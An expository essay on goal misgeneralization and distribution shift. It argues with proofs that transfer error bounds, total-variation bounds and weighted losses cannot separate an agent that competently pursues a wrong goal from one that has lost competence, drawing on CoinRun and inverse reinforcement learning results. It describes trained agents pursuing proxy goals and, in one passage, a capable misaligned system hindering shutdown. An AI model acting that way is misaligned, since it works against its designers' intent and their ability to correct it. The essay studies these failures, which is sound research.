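# Why error bounds under distribution shift cannot tell a wrong goal from lost competence

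## Two ways to fail on unfamiliar data, and what an error bound promises

Machine learning fits computer systems to examples instead of having people write out each response by hand. Most of its theory assumes that the training examples and the situations the system later meets come from the same probability distribution, so that each kind of situation turns up about as often in use as in training. This assumption often fails in practice. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that is trained on current users' email and then given to a new user, whose email looks different. Researchers call such a change *distribution shift*. The system trains on situations from the *source distribution* and is later judged on situations from the *target distribution*.

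A system can do badly on the target distribution because it no longer works there, or because it works well but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Learning theorists have proved many inequalities, called *transfer bounds*, that limit how badly a system can do on average after a shift. But an average is a single number and can't distinguish these two failures, which call for different responses.

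### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) provides the usual illustration, using a modified version of the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, worth 10. In the training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learns to get there reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally runs past it to the end of the level.

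The reward was specified correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out in its account of the case that the agent received the reward if and only if it collected the coin. But "collect the coin" and "go to the end of the level" lead to the same behaviour as long as the coin stays at the end.

Some vocabulary is needed to say this exactly. The agent's *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule by which it chooses actions: for each situation it gives the probability of each action. A *reward function*, $R$, assigns a number to each step of play. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it can expect. In the notation of Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, the return in a level $\theta$ is

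$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state of the game and the agent's action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *regret* is the shortfall from the best return that any policy could achieve in that level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

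Averaging either quantity over a distribution of levels gives the policy's return or regret on that distribution. Without discounting, an agent that always gets the coin has a return of 10 and a regret of 0, while one that gets it in half the levels has a return of 5 and a regret of 5.

Learning theorists more often use *loss*, a number that measures how badly a system did on one input, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The *expected loss* is the average loss over a distribution. For the spam filter, the loss is 1 if the filter sorts a message wrongly and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is the error rate. For the coin agent, we can treat each level as an input and define the loss as the regret divided by 10.

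Moving the coin raises the agent's expected loss. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes two ways this can happen to a policy that behaved well on its training distribution. In *capability misgeneralization*, the policy acts incompetently in the new situations, so the figure falls into a pit or jams against an obstacle. In *goal misgeneralization*, the policy competently advances an unintended goal, so the figure clears every pit and obstacle on its way to the wrong place. The *intended objective* here is to reach the coin. Reaching the right-hand end is a *proxy objective*, a different goal that matches the intended one on the source but not on the target.

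Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy objective in that level is also optimal for the intended one. A level with the coin at the far end is an example. An agent that pursues the proxy as well as possible on such levels never earns less reward for doing so, so the reward cannot correct it, however long training lasts. According to Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, which goal the agent learns depends instead on the model's inductive bias (its built-in tendency to learn some rules over others that fit the data equally well) and on chance factors such as the random numbers used to start training.

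Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with a badly chosen reward. If the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level, running past the coin would have earned full reward, and the fault would lie in the reward function. Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, says that competent but undesirable behaviour points to a misspecified reward if it scores high on the original reward, and is goal misgeneralization if it scores low. He adds that the distinction is less clear when the new environment is so unlike the old one that there are several reasonable ways to extend the original reward to it. A reader of his essay pointed out that "competent" cannot mean "high-reward" or "desirable" here, since goal misgeneralization is competent behaviour that is neither. The distinction therefore depends on a looser idea, that the system is fairly good at whatever it is doing,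 which is not yet a definition.

### Why it matters which failure occurred

The distinction matters mainly because competence makes a wrong goal more dangerous. An agent that has lost its capabilities can cause accidents, but Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

The coin game cannot show this because its worst score is zero. Shah and colleagues study an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert partner often shows the way, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turn the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent, which is capability misgeneralization. When they replace the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in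 the wrong order, the agent skilfully follows this partner past many obstacles and collects repeated penalties, even though it can observe the rewards it has received. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, much more than the agent earned by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal.

A wrong goal does not always produce the larger loss. In the coin game, an agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it now and then on its way to the wall, so it will score slightly better than one that never leaves the start. Langosco and colleagues are concerned about what a capable system with the wrong goal could do in a setting where it could cause more harm than in a platform game.

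The remedies differ as well. Ngo and colleagues consider a policy that plans with two learned components, one that predicts the result of each action and one that estimates the reward for that result. Better predictions should reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward estimates are systematically wrong, better predictions can do harm, because the policy plans more effectively towards the wrong goal. So an engineer who sees only a high loss and responds with the usual improvements may make the problem worse.

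None of this settles how often goal misgeneralization happens. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to display it, and that such examples give little information about its frequency. Researchers are still studying the question in current systems. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's errors into a consistent part and a part that varies between attempts, and calls the varying share *error-incoherence*. On this account, consistent error looks like pursuit of the wrong objective, and inconsistent error looks like an industrial accident. This distinction only roughly matches the one between goal and capability misgeneralization, because a figure that jams against the same obstacle every time shows a capability failure that is also consistent.

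### From two axes to two definitions

The distinction is older than its present name. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, separated "benign" failures, in which a system does not act capably in a new situation, from "malign" ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective. A year later Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, gave the idea the form that later writers took up. His short note grew out of work on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a report by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about *mesa-optimisers*: trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one used in training. (The coin agent need not be one. Goal misgeneralization can occur without any such search.)

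Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working away from its training data. Engineers normally treat it as a single quantity, but Mikulik proposed two axes, something like "capabilities" and "alignment". A system with low capability gets confused in new situations, while a system high on both axes does what its designers want. The worrying case is high capability with low alignment, where a sufficiently able system might, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down. More robustness is therefore not always better. If a system's goal will diverge from the intended one, its designers may prefer it to be thoroughly confused.

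Mikulik also acknowledged that the single scale had the advantage of being measurable, by comparing performance on the training distribution with performance off it. His two axes did not yet have an obvious grounding in measurable quantities. A reader suggested grounding them by inferring a reward function from how the system behaves in new situations, training a fresh system until it does equally well on that reward, and counting the training steps required. This assumes that one can infer the right reward function from the behaviour.

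Another reader asked whether any failures of capability are not also failures of objective. Someone replied with the example of a robot that plans by search. Its designers wrote the reward function by hand, so its goal is known, but it often does badly in new surroundings because its search isn't good enough for the problem. The person who gave the example granted that one could redescribe the robot as perfectly pursuing some odd objective, but thought this went too far, because people have more evidence than behaviour alone and can often find out by experiment which failure they are looking at.

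In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger (2020) called an agent *capability robust* if it performs well on the objective its behaviour appears to serve, even off its training distribution. He called it *objective robust* if that apparent objective, pursued without mistakes, fits the training objective. Following this terminology, Langosco and colleagues wrote of "objective robustness failure" in an early version of their paper. They then switched to Shah and colleagues' term "goal misgeneralization", the name used today, partly to avoid confusion with misspecified rewards.

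The two papers define goal misgeneralization differently. For Langosco and colleagues, it occurs when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward. For Shah and colleagues, it occurs when a model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Suppose the coin agent runs to the wall because it cannot recognise a coin anywhere else. This can still be goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, but Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. Neither definition requires the machine to have anything like a desire, and each paper proposes a way to make its definition testable.

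### What a transfer bound promises

A mathematically minded reader complained that Hubinger's phrase "performs well" doesn't specify how well. No agent can be expected to do very well off its training distribution unless something limits how far the distribution can shift. Transfer bounds provide both a number for the performance and a measure of the shift.

The best-known bound is that of Ben-David and colleagues, who work with classifiers that answer yes or no. Take any classifier of a given type. Its expected loss on the target, they prove, is at most its expected loss on the source, plus a term for how far the two distributions differ, plus the combined loss on source and target of the best single classifier of that type. (A further term allows for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample, and shrinks as the sample grows.)

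The term for the difference between the distributions counts only differences that could matter to classifiers of the type in question. Engineers can estimate it without right answers from the target by mixing source and target examples and training a classifier to tell them apart. The more easily this classifier succeeds, the further apart the distributions are. The combined loss of the best classifier is harder to measure because that requires right answers from the target. The bound includes this loss because, if no classifier of the given type does well on both distributions, good results on the source are no reason to expect good results on the target.

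Later bounds mostly have the same form. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates many of them, and most add to the source loss a measure of divergence and a term that cannot be estimated from the available data. The survey concerns the case where the distribution changes but the task stays the same. The coin agent fits this case because its task after the shift is still to fetch the coin.

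For such an agent, a bound of this kend would mean roughly that if the agent seldom misses the coin in the training levels, and the new levels do not differ too much from them, then its average shortfall in the new levels cannot exceed a certain amount. This guarantee is valuable, and it holds for every policy the theorem covers, regardless of the policy's internal workings and without requiring a theory of goals. It can also be weak, because after a large shift the bound may exceed the worst possible loss and so rule out nothing.

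Now suppose the coin is on a ledge, well off the route to the wall, and two agents play. One gets stuck at the first obstacle. The other clears every obstacle, passes under the ledge and reaches the wall. Both have a return of 0, a regret of 10 and a loss of 1, so we cannot tell from a bound on the expected loss, or even from the exact loss, which agent has lost its competence and which is pursuing the wrong goal.

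## The mathematical argument: what a transfer bound controls and what it leaves open

A bound that cannot distinguish these two agents may still be useful. *Distributional shifts*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, explains why one might want such a bound. As the situations a system meets become less like its training data, catastrophic behaviour that was very rare in training can become probable. On this description, according to the entry, guarantees that hold under a shift would seem to solve much of *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the goal its designers trained it for. Whether they would depends on what such a guarantee controls. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is a good example to examine because its proof takes only a few lines and shows where each term comes from.

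### The bound and its proof

In their setting, a trained system is a *hypothesis*, $h$, a function that answers 0 or 1 for each input. A spam filter, for example, answers 1 for spam. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ for the probability that $h$ answers wrongly on an input from the source distribution, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for the same probability on the target. These are its expected losses. Write $\mathcal{H}$ for the class of hypotheses that the learning method could produce, such as all the filters that give each word a weight and add the weights up. Leaving sampling error aside, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

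$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda .$$

The last term, the *joint error* $\lambda$, is the combined source and target error of the best single hypothesis in the class. The middle term is half the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence. Take any two hypotheses in the class and consider the inputs on which they give different answers. Such inputs may be rare on the source and common on the target, or the reverse. The divergence is twice the largest gap of this kind that any pair produces:

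$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_S[h\neq h']-\Pr_T[h\neq h']\Big| .$$

Half of it therefore lies between 0 and 1, like the error itself.

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the hypothesis that achieves the joint error. Whenever $h$ answers wrongly, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So the target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the frequency with which they disagree on the target. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree on the target at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ more often than on the source. And on the source they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. In symbols,

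$$\begin{aligned}\varepsilon_T(h)&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*)+\Pr_T[h\neq h^*]\\&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*)+\Pr_S[h\neq h^*]+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}\\&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} ,\end{aligned}$$

and the two errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$.

The full theorem has a further term for sampling error, which can be enormous. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon product reviews, with classifiers that judged whether a review was positive from its counts of 1,600 common words and word pairs. They had at most 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each kind of product. At 95% confidence, these figures give a sampling term of about 9, when the worst possible error is 1. The researchers said they had much too little data for meaningful numbers, and they used a simplified version that omits this term. It was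 a good guide. With clothing reviews as the target, classifiers made more errors when their training reviews were further from clothing reviews by the estimated distance. But for books and DVDs, that distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing.

They also left out $\lambda$ because they expected one classifier, which gives positive words a positive weight and negative words a negative one, to work for any product. Anyone with enough labelled target data to check this assumption would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. According to *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), $\lambda$ is usually intractable to compute for the classes of classifier people use in practice, and it often makes the bound very loose. The paper proves an alternative bound that replaces $\lambda$ with a measure of how far the right answers differ between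 source and target.

Some such term is necessary. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied learners that see labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They proved that success cannot be guaranteed unless the inputs are similarly distributed and some hypothesis in the class has low error on both distributions. This holds even if the right answer for each input stays the same, as in the coin game. A popular remedy, giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target, does not guarantee success either. The paper describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, but where the remedy greatly improves the result in one and badly worsens it in the other.

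### The same guarantee for every system with the same source error

Of the terms on the right-hand side of the bound, only the source error depends on the trained system. The divergence is a maximum over all pairs of hypotheses in the class and $\lambda$ is a minimum over the whole class, so both are the same whichever hypothesis training produces. Any two systems from the same class with equal source error therefore get equal guarantees.

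If two systems have both learned the training task perfectly, the guarantee for each is $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}+\lambda$. One may have learned the intended objective, and the other a proxy or a set of habits that will fail after the shift. Better estimates of the divergence or of $\lambda$ would change the guarantee by the same amount for both systems.

The terms allow a limited diagnosis. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, a high source error means that ordinary training failed, while a large joint error means that no single classifier can serve both distributions. But if an agent always gets the coin in training, and some policy in the class could get it wherever it lies, the source error and the joint error $\lambda$ are both zero. Only the divergence term then allows for errors after the shift, and it is the same whether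 the agent has lost a skill or learned a wrong goal.

More recent bounds answer part of this criticism, because in them the trained system appears a second time. The version that Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, takes as standard replaces the divergence with

$$\mathrm{disc}_h(S,T)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\Big(\Pr_T[h\neq f]-\Pr_S[h\neq f]\Big).$$

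One member of each pair is now the trained system, so the maximum runs over fewer comparisons and is often smaller. Two systems with the same source error can therefore have different guarantees. Stavropoulos also shows that a suitable training method can remove the source error from the bound almost entirely, leaving only $\lambda$, this discrepancy and a small remainder.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, made the same idea computable. They write that classical bounds are usually vacuous in practice. Their own bound starts from the fact that a classifier's target error equals its source error plus the increase in how often it disagrees with the right answers. Since the right answers on the target are unknown, they train a "critic", a second classifier that agrees with the first as much as possible on the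 source and disagrees with it as much as possible on the target. They then assume that the classifier's disagreement with the right answers increases no more than its disagreement with the critic. On a wide range of image benchmarks, the resulting bound held in nearly every case and remained informative even where accuracy had dropped by as much as 70%.

This is a real advance, because the bound applies to the network at hand rather than to the worst member of its class, but it still limits only the target error. It depends on how often the network and the critic disagree, not on which wrong answers the network gives or whether they form a pattern. An upper bound that holds after accuracy has collapsed must be high, so the engineer learns that up to some large share of the answers may be wrong, and still has to find out why. Better mathematics could not remove the assumption about the critic,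 since Rosenfeld and Garg themselves say it is fundamentally impossible to bound error under distribution shift without assumptions.

### What a disagreement costs

Ben-David and colleagues do not work out how much the bound charges for a particular failure, but the price follows directly from their definitions. Suppose the class contains a perfect labeller $f^*$, a hypothesis that answers correctly on every input from both distributions. Then $\lambda=0$. Suppose also that the trained system $h$ has no source error but a target error of $\varepsilon$. Let $D$ be the region where they differ, that is, the set of inputs on which $h$ and $f^*$ give different answers. Because $f^*$ is always right, $D$ contains exactly the inputs that $h$ gets wrong, so

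$$\Pr_S[D]=0,\qquad \Pr_T[D]=\varepsilon .$$

Now $h$ and $f^*$ are one of the pairs over which the divergence takes its maximum. Therefore

$$\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)\;\ge\;\big|\Pr_S[D]-\Pr_T[D]\big|=\varepsilon .$$

The region enters the calculation only through its probability under the target distribution, so it makes no difference what $h$ does inside it. There, $h$ may answer at random, repeat one useless answer, or follow a consistent rule that happened to match the right one in training. The same is true of the sharper bounds. Setting $f=f^*$ in the discrepancy of Stavropoulos gives $\mathrm{disc}_h\ge\varepsilon$ by the same argument, whether $h$ has learned the wrong goal or lost competence.

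The inequality also limits both failures at once when the divergence is small. If half the divergence is only 0.05, a hypothesis with zero source error can differ from $f^*$ on at most 5% of the target. But $D$ has probability zero on the source, so source examples cannot show what the system will do there. *From Approximation to Emergence* contains a matching impossibility result: when the target includes inputs the source never produces, no learner that sees only source data can guarantee low error on both of two possible target tasks. In the coin game, the two tasks could be "fetch the coin" and "reach the end of the level".

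### Two policies with equal loss

Suppose two policies, A and B, train on levels with the coin at the far end, and both always get it. Researchers then test them on 100 new levels where the coin is somewhere before the end and play continues after an agent touches it. Policy A runs to the end of every level and happens to touch the coin on the way in 40 of them. Policy B heads for the coin in every level, but it gets stuck at an obstacle in 60 and takes the coin and stops in the other 40.

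| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Source loss | 0 | 0 |
| Coins collected in 100 shifted levels | 40 | 40 |
| Target loss | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average intended return on the target (coin worth 10) | 4 | 4 |
| Times it reaches the end of the level | 100 | 0 |

We can apply the theorem by treating each level as one input and having a policy's hypothesis output 1 if the policy gets the coin in that level and 0 otherwise. If every level can be solved, the right answer is always 1, and the hypothesis's error is the share of levels in which the policy misses the coin. If the class also contains a policy that always gets the coin, $\lambda$ is zero and half the divergence is at least 0.6, though it may well be larger. If the class contains a policy that fetches the coin only when it lies at the end, that policy is always right on the source and always wrong on the target, so half the divergence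 is 1 and the bound allows any error on the target.

Now suppose that A and B miss the coin in the same 60 levels. Their losses then agree in every level, not just on average, so A and B are the same hypothesis in the theorem's terms. No bound that takes this hypothesis as input, however sharp, can give A and B different values, and this includes the bounds of Stavropoulos and of Rosenfeld and Garg. Recording only whether the agent got the coin removes the difference between the policies before any theorem is applied.

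Only the last row of the table separates the two policies, and it is there because someone thought of the end of the level as a possible goal and counted how often each policy reached it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to make a similar measurement in their experiments. They wanted to treat low reward as a sign of goal misgeneralization, but agents that had stopped working could also have earned low reward. So they also measured how well the agents did on the proxy objective, which they had never used in training. In one game, where a mouse collects keys to open chests, they found it hard to say exactly what the proxy was, so they counted the keys the mouse carried instead. The levels that could reveal a difference had at most three chests within reach, so carrying more than three keys suggested that the mouse was giving too much priority to collecting them.

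*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes the same requirement in its definition of goal misgeneralization, which says the agent must remain robustly capable with respect to the wrong goal in the new situations. The expected loss on the intended task doesn't show whether it does. Even if policy A arrives 100 times out of 100, there is some doubt about whether it is pursuing a goal, because an agent with a fixed habit of running to the right would produce the same count. Inferring a goal from behaviour is a separate problem with its own ambiguities.

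### One bound for every reward

If the trouble is that a bound covers only one objective, it seems natural to look for a bound that covers all of them. One exists, and its proof is short. Call the complete record of one play, with every state and action, a *trajectory*. A given policy produces one distribution of trajectories on the source and another on the target. The *total variation* between these distributions, $\delta$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. Let $G$ be any return, scaled so that the worst trajectory gets 0 and the best gets 1. Then

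$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_T[G]-\mathbb{E}_S[G]\,\big|\le\delta .$$

Turning one distribution into the other requires moving probability $\delta$ from some trajectories to others. Since no two trajectories differ in return by more than 1, this changes the average return by at most $\delta$.

Transfer bounds have taken this form since the theory began. Ben-David and colleagues start with a theorem that uses twice the total variation, plus a term for any change in the right answers. Tian's university slides (2024, *Lecture 2*) give a version without the doubling. Ben-David and colleagues then moved to their own divergence because nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it counts even differences between the distributions that could never affect a hypothesis in the class.

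Counting every difference is useful here because it makes $\delta$ independent of the reward. A single value therefore limits the change in the intended return, the proxy return and every other return. Suppose an agent earns the full return of 1 on both objectives in training, and $\delta$ is 0.05. After the shift, it still earns at least 0.95 on each, so it continues to do nearly everything its designers want, whichever goal it has.

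Policy A's scaled intended return falls from 1 to 0.4, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.6. Every training trajectory contains a coin at the end of the level and no trajectory in the new levels does, so the two distributions don't overlap and $\delta$ is in fact 1. The inequality then allows any return from 0 to 1.

This holds in general. When an agent earns the full return on both objectives in training, both returns lie between $1-\delta$ and 1 after the shift, so they cannot differ by more than $\delta$. A wide gap between them is only possible if $\delta$ is large, and then the guarantee is weak. The inequality is strongest when the returns on the two objectives barely differ, which is also when it matters least which objective the agent has learned.

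A coarser record of play partly solves this problem. Suppose the new levels differ from the old ones only in the position of the coin, and policy A ignores the coin. If the record contains only the agent's path through the level, the distribution of A's records does not change, so $\delta$ for these records is 0. Every reward that depends only on the path then keeps its expected value. Reaching the end is such a reward, so A must reach the end as often on the new levels as on the old ones. This guarantee does not cover collecting the coin, because the path does not show where the coin was.

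So a transfer bound can certify that an agent remains competent at something other than its intended task. It does so here only because someone knew that A ignores the coin and chose to examine rewards that depend on the path. A theory that distinguishes a wrong goal from lost competence would need guarantees over a set of objectives and a good reason for choosing that set.

### When the certified error is small

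There is an obvious reply to all of this. If the bound on the target error is small enough, it hardly matters how the remaining errors divide into kinds. To see how far the reply goes, suppose that every error on the target comes from one of the two failures. Write $p_{\text{goal}}$ for the probability of a competent act towards the wrong goal and $p_{\text{cap}}$ for the probability of a breakdown. Then

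$$\varepsilon_T=p_{\text{goal}}+p_{\text{cap}} .$$

A transfer bound limits the sum of the two failure probabilities. The sum splits into 0.6 and 0 for policy A, and into 0 and 0.6 for policy B. But neither probability can exceed the sum, so a certified error of 0.001 means that both failures are rare on that target. The reply is correct to this extent, and an engineer with such a certificate knows something valuable about goal misgeneralization without any theory of goals.

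How rare is rare enough depends on how often people use the system. If the error is 0.001 and there are 10,000 independent uses, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1-0.999^{10{,}000}\approx 0.99995,$$

or about 99.995%, and the expected number of failures is ten. Ten stalled agents may be a nuisance. Ten competent acts towards a wrong goal may be much worse, and the certificate is the same in both cases. To bring the probability of any failure in 10,000 uses below 1%, the error would have to be about one in a million. Even an engineer who could test the system directly on the target would need about three million independent trials without a single failure to establish that at 95% confidence.

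The certificate also applies to only one target distribution. A region with a probability of 0.001 under that distribution can make up most of a system's inputs under another, perhaps because the users have changed or because someone is looking for inputs that make the system fail. The warning in *distributional shifts* that rare behaviour can become probable therefore applies again after every new shift.

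An error bound can be small only if the system makes few errors after the shift, which is not true in the cases that prompted the argument. When a policy misses the coin in 60% of the new levels, no valid upper bound on its error can be below 0.6.

### Putting a price on harm

A more ambitious reply is to change the loss. If a competent wrong act is worse than a breakdown, the loss can reflect this. Suppose that getting the coin costs nothing, stalling costs 1 and a competent wrong act costs 100. These prices are invented, but any large ratio would serve. The expected loss on the target is now

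$$L_T=100\,p_{\text{goal}}+p_{\text{cap}} .$$

Policy A has an expected loss of 60 and policy B has an expected loss of 0.6, so measuring the loss distinguishes them if the penalties are set correctly.

Transfer theory can in principle accommodate such a loss. Ben-David and colleagues remark that the joint error $\lambda$ takes its particular form from the triangle inequality for classification error, and that other losses lead to other bounds. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) develops a distance between distributions that works with arbitrary loss functions, and derives bounds for a wide family of losses.

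The weights also widen the range of the loss, which loosens the bound. Suppose two systems have zero source loss and the total variation between source and target is 0.02. Under the ordinary loss, the expected error is at most 0.02, so neither competent wrong acts (from a wrong goal) nor stalls (from lost competence) can occur on more than 2% of inputs. The weighted loss assigns 100 to a competent wrong act and 1 to a stall, so its range is 100 times as wide and the bound on expected loss rises to $100\times0.02=2$. This still limits competent wrong acts to 2% of inputs, as the ordinary bound did, but it no longer rules out a system that stalls on every input, because that system's expected loss is only 1.

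Mansour and colleagues' distance can give a tighter bound than this crude calculation, because it depends on the loss and on the class of hypotheses. But if the class contains a perfect system and another that has no source loss but competently pursues a wrong goal on a share $\varepsilon$ of the target, any bound on target loss that covers the whole class must be at least $100\varepsilon$. To get a small bound, someone would first have to show that the class contains no such system, or that training avoids it, which is what the bound was supposed to help with.

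A wider range also makes estimation harder. Hoeffding's inequality, which Ben-David and colleagues use in their proofs, is the usual tool for judging how far a sample average may lie from the true average. By this inequality, the number of examples required for a given absolute accuracy grows with the square of the range, so a loss that runs from 0 to 100 needs 10,000 times as many examples as one that runs from 0 to 1.

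Even where the statistics work out, someone has to recognise a competent wrong act to assign it a loss of 100. Anyone who can do this for each input can simply count such acts, without needing a special loss to reveal them. Sometimes the environment's own scoring is enough to identify them. In the sphere game of Shah and colleagues, the agent that followed the wrong partner collected so many penalties for wrong visits that its low score is itself evidence of skill, because an agent that gets stuck rarely collects that many. This evidence came from a measured score, whereas an upper bound on the loss would only have limited how low the score could be.

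The loss assigned to a failure also depends on its consequences rather than its cause. A self-driving car that stalls on a railway crossing has lost competence, and this may do more harm than many trips in which a car drives competently to the wrong address because it has the wrong goal. If a designer sets the loss for both failures according to harm, it will be a useful measure of danger but a poor test of which failure occurred.

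The total-variation bound also requires a bounded loss, because it multiplies $\delta$ by the range of the loss. If the "arbitrarily bad states" that worry Langosco and colleagues are literally arbitrarily bad, the loss has no upper limit, and the bound gives no finite guarantee for any $\delta$ above zero.

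## Why full knowledge of behaviour still does not fix the goal

An expected loss leaves out almost everything an agent did, but even a complete record would not be enough to tell a wrong goal from lost competence. Suppose engineers know the agent's whole policy on the target distribution, including what it would do in situations it has not yet met, and can predict its behaviour there exactly. They still cannot work out from the policy alone what the agent's goal is, or how good the agent is at pursuing it.

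Developers need to know which goal the agent has before they try to improve it. Policy B heads for the coin but gets stuck at obstacles, so better jumping would help it. Policy A runs to the end of every level, and better jumping would only get it there sooner.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this problem for people. A machine meant to serve someone might try to infer that person's preferences from their behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Most methods assume that people act optimally apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. The machine therefore knows neither the person's reward function, $R$, nor their *planner*, $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skills,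 biases and blind spots. A pair $(p,R)$ is *compatible* with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

The mathematics applies whether or not the policy belongs to a person. For the coin agent, $R$ is the goal and $p$ is the competence.

Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into $\pi$. The proof uses a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. So even complete knowledge of $\pi$ does not rule out any reward function.

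Three compatible pairs are easy to construct. Let $R_\pi$ be the reward function that equals 1 whenever the agent does what $\pi$ would do, and 0 otherwise.

- A perfect planner with the reward $R_\pi$ produces $\pi$, because following $\pi$ earns the maximum at every step.
- A perfect anti-planner, which always picks the worst action available, produces $\pi$ from the reversed reward $-R_\pi$.
- A planner that ignores its reward and always outputs $\pi$ produces it from a reward of zero everywhere.

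On the first account, policy B jams against an obstacle because its goal is to jam there. On the second, B's goal is to avoid everything it does, and it always fails. On the third, B has no goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs *degenerate*.

Less artificial pairs of planner and reward have the same problem. If $(p,R)$ is compatible with a policy, so is $(-p,-R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that does for any reward what $p$ would do for its negative. A clumsy agent that wants the coin therefore behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid the coin but plans, just as clumsily, as if it wanted it.

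A machine that acts on a wrong guess about the reward can do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, for any policy a machine follows without knowing the true reward, some reward function gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret. This is because a policy's regret under $R$ and its regret under $-R$ add up to the gap between the best and worst returns under $R$, so one of the two must be at least half that gap.

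### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference does not help identify a goal from behaviour. They measure the simplicity of an object by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

A program that outputs the simplest pair compatible with $\pi$ needs only one more step to output $\pi$, which is to apply the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn $\pi$ into any of the three degenerate pairs, so each of them is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. The negated pair $(-p,-R)$ is about as complex as $(p,R)$, because it only adds two minus signs.

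The result depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the true pair and every other pair needs an extremely long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c-reasonable* if the steps just described add at most $c$ to the length of a program. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs lie within $c$ of the minimum. It is a matter of judgement how small $c$ should be, and defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

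They also argue that the pair people would accept as the right one is not close to the minimum, though they call this a conjecture. A reasonable account of someone's biases has to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what that person will pay for chocolate, and why it seems to change what they will pay for wine by less. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even within one person, so the policy alone does not contain them. People have also long looked for a simple recipe without finding one.

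These arguments are weaker than the proofs. They show that the right pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour. If a person does plan towards a reward, the shortest description of their behaviour may include that plan and reward. The conjecture has even less support for a game-playing agent, because all the evidence for it is about people. Even if the right pair were the simplest, the degenerate and negated pairs would still be within $c$ of it. The choice between them would depend on small differences in program length, which can change with the programming language.

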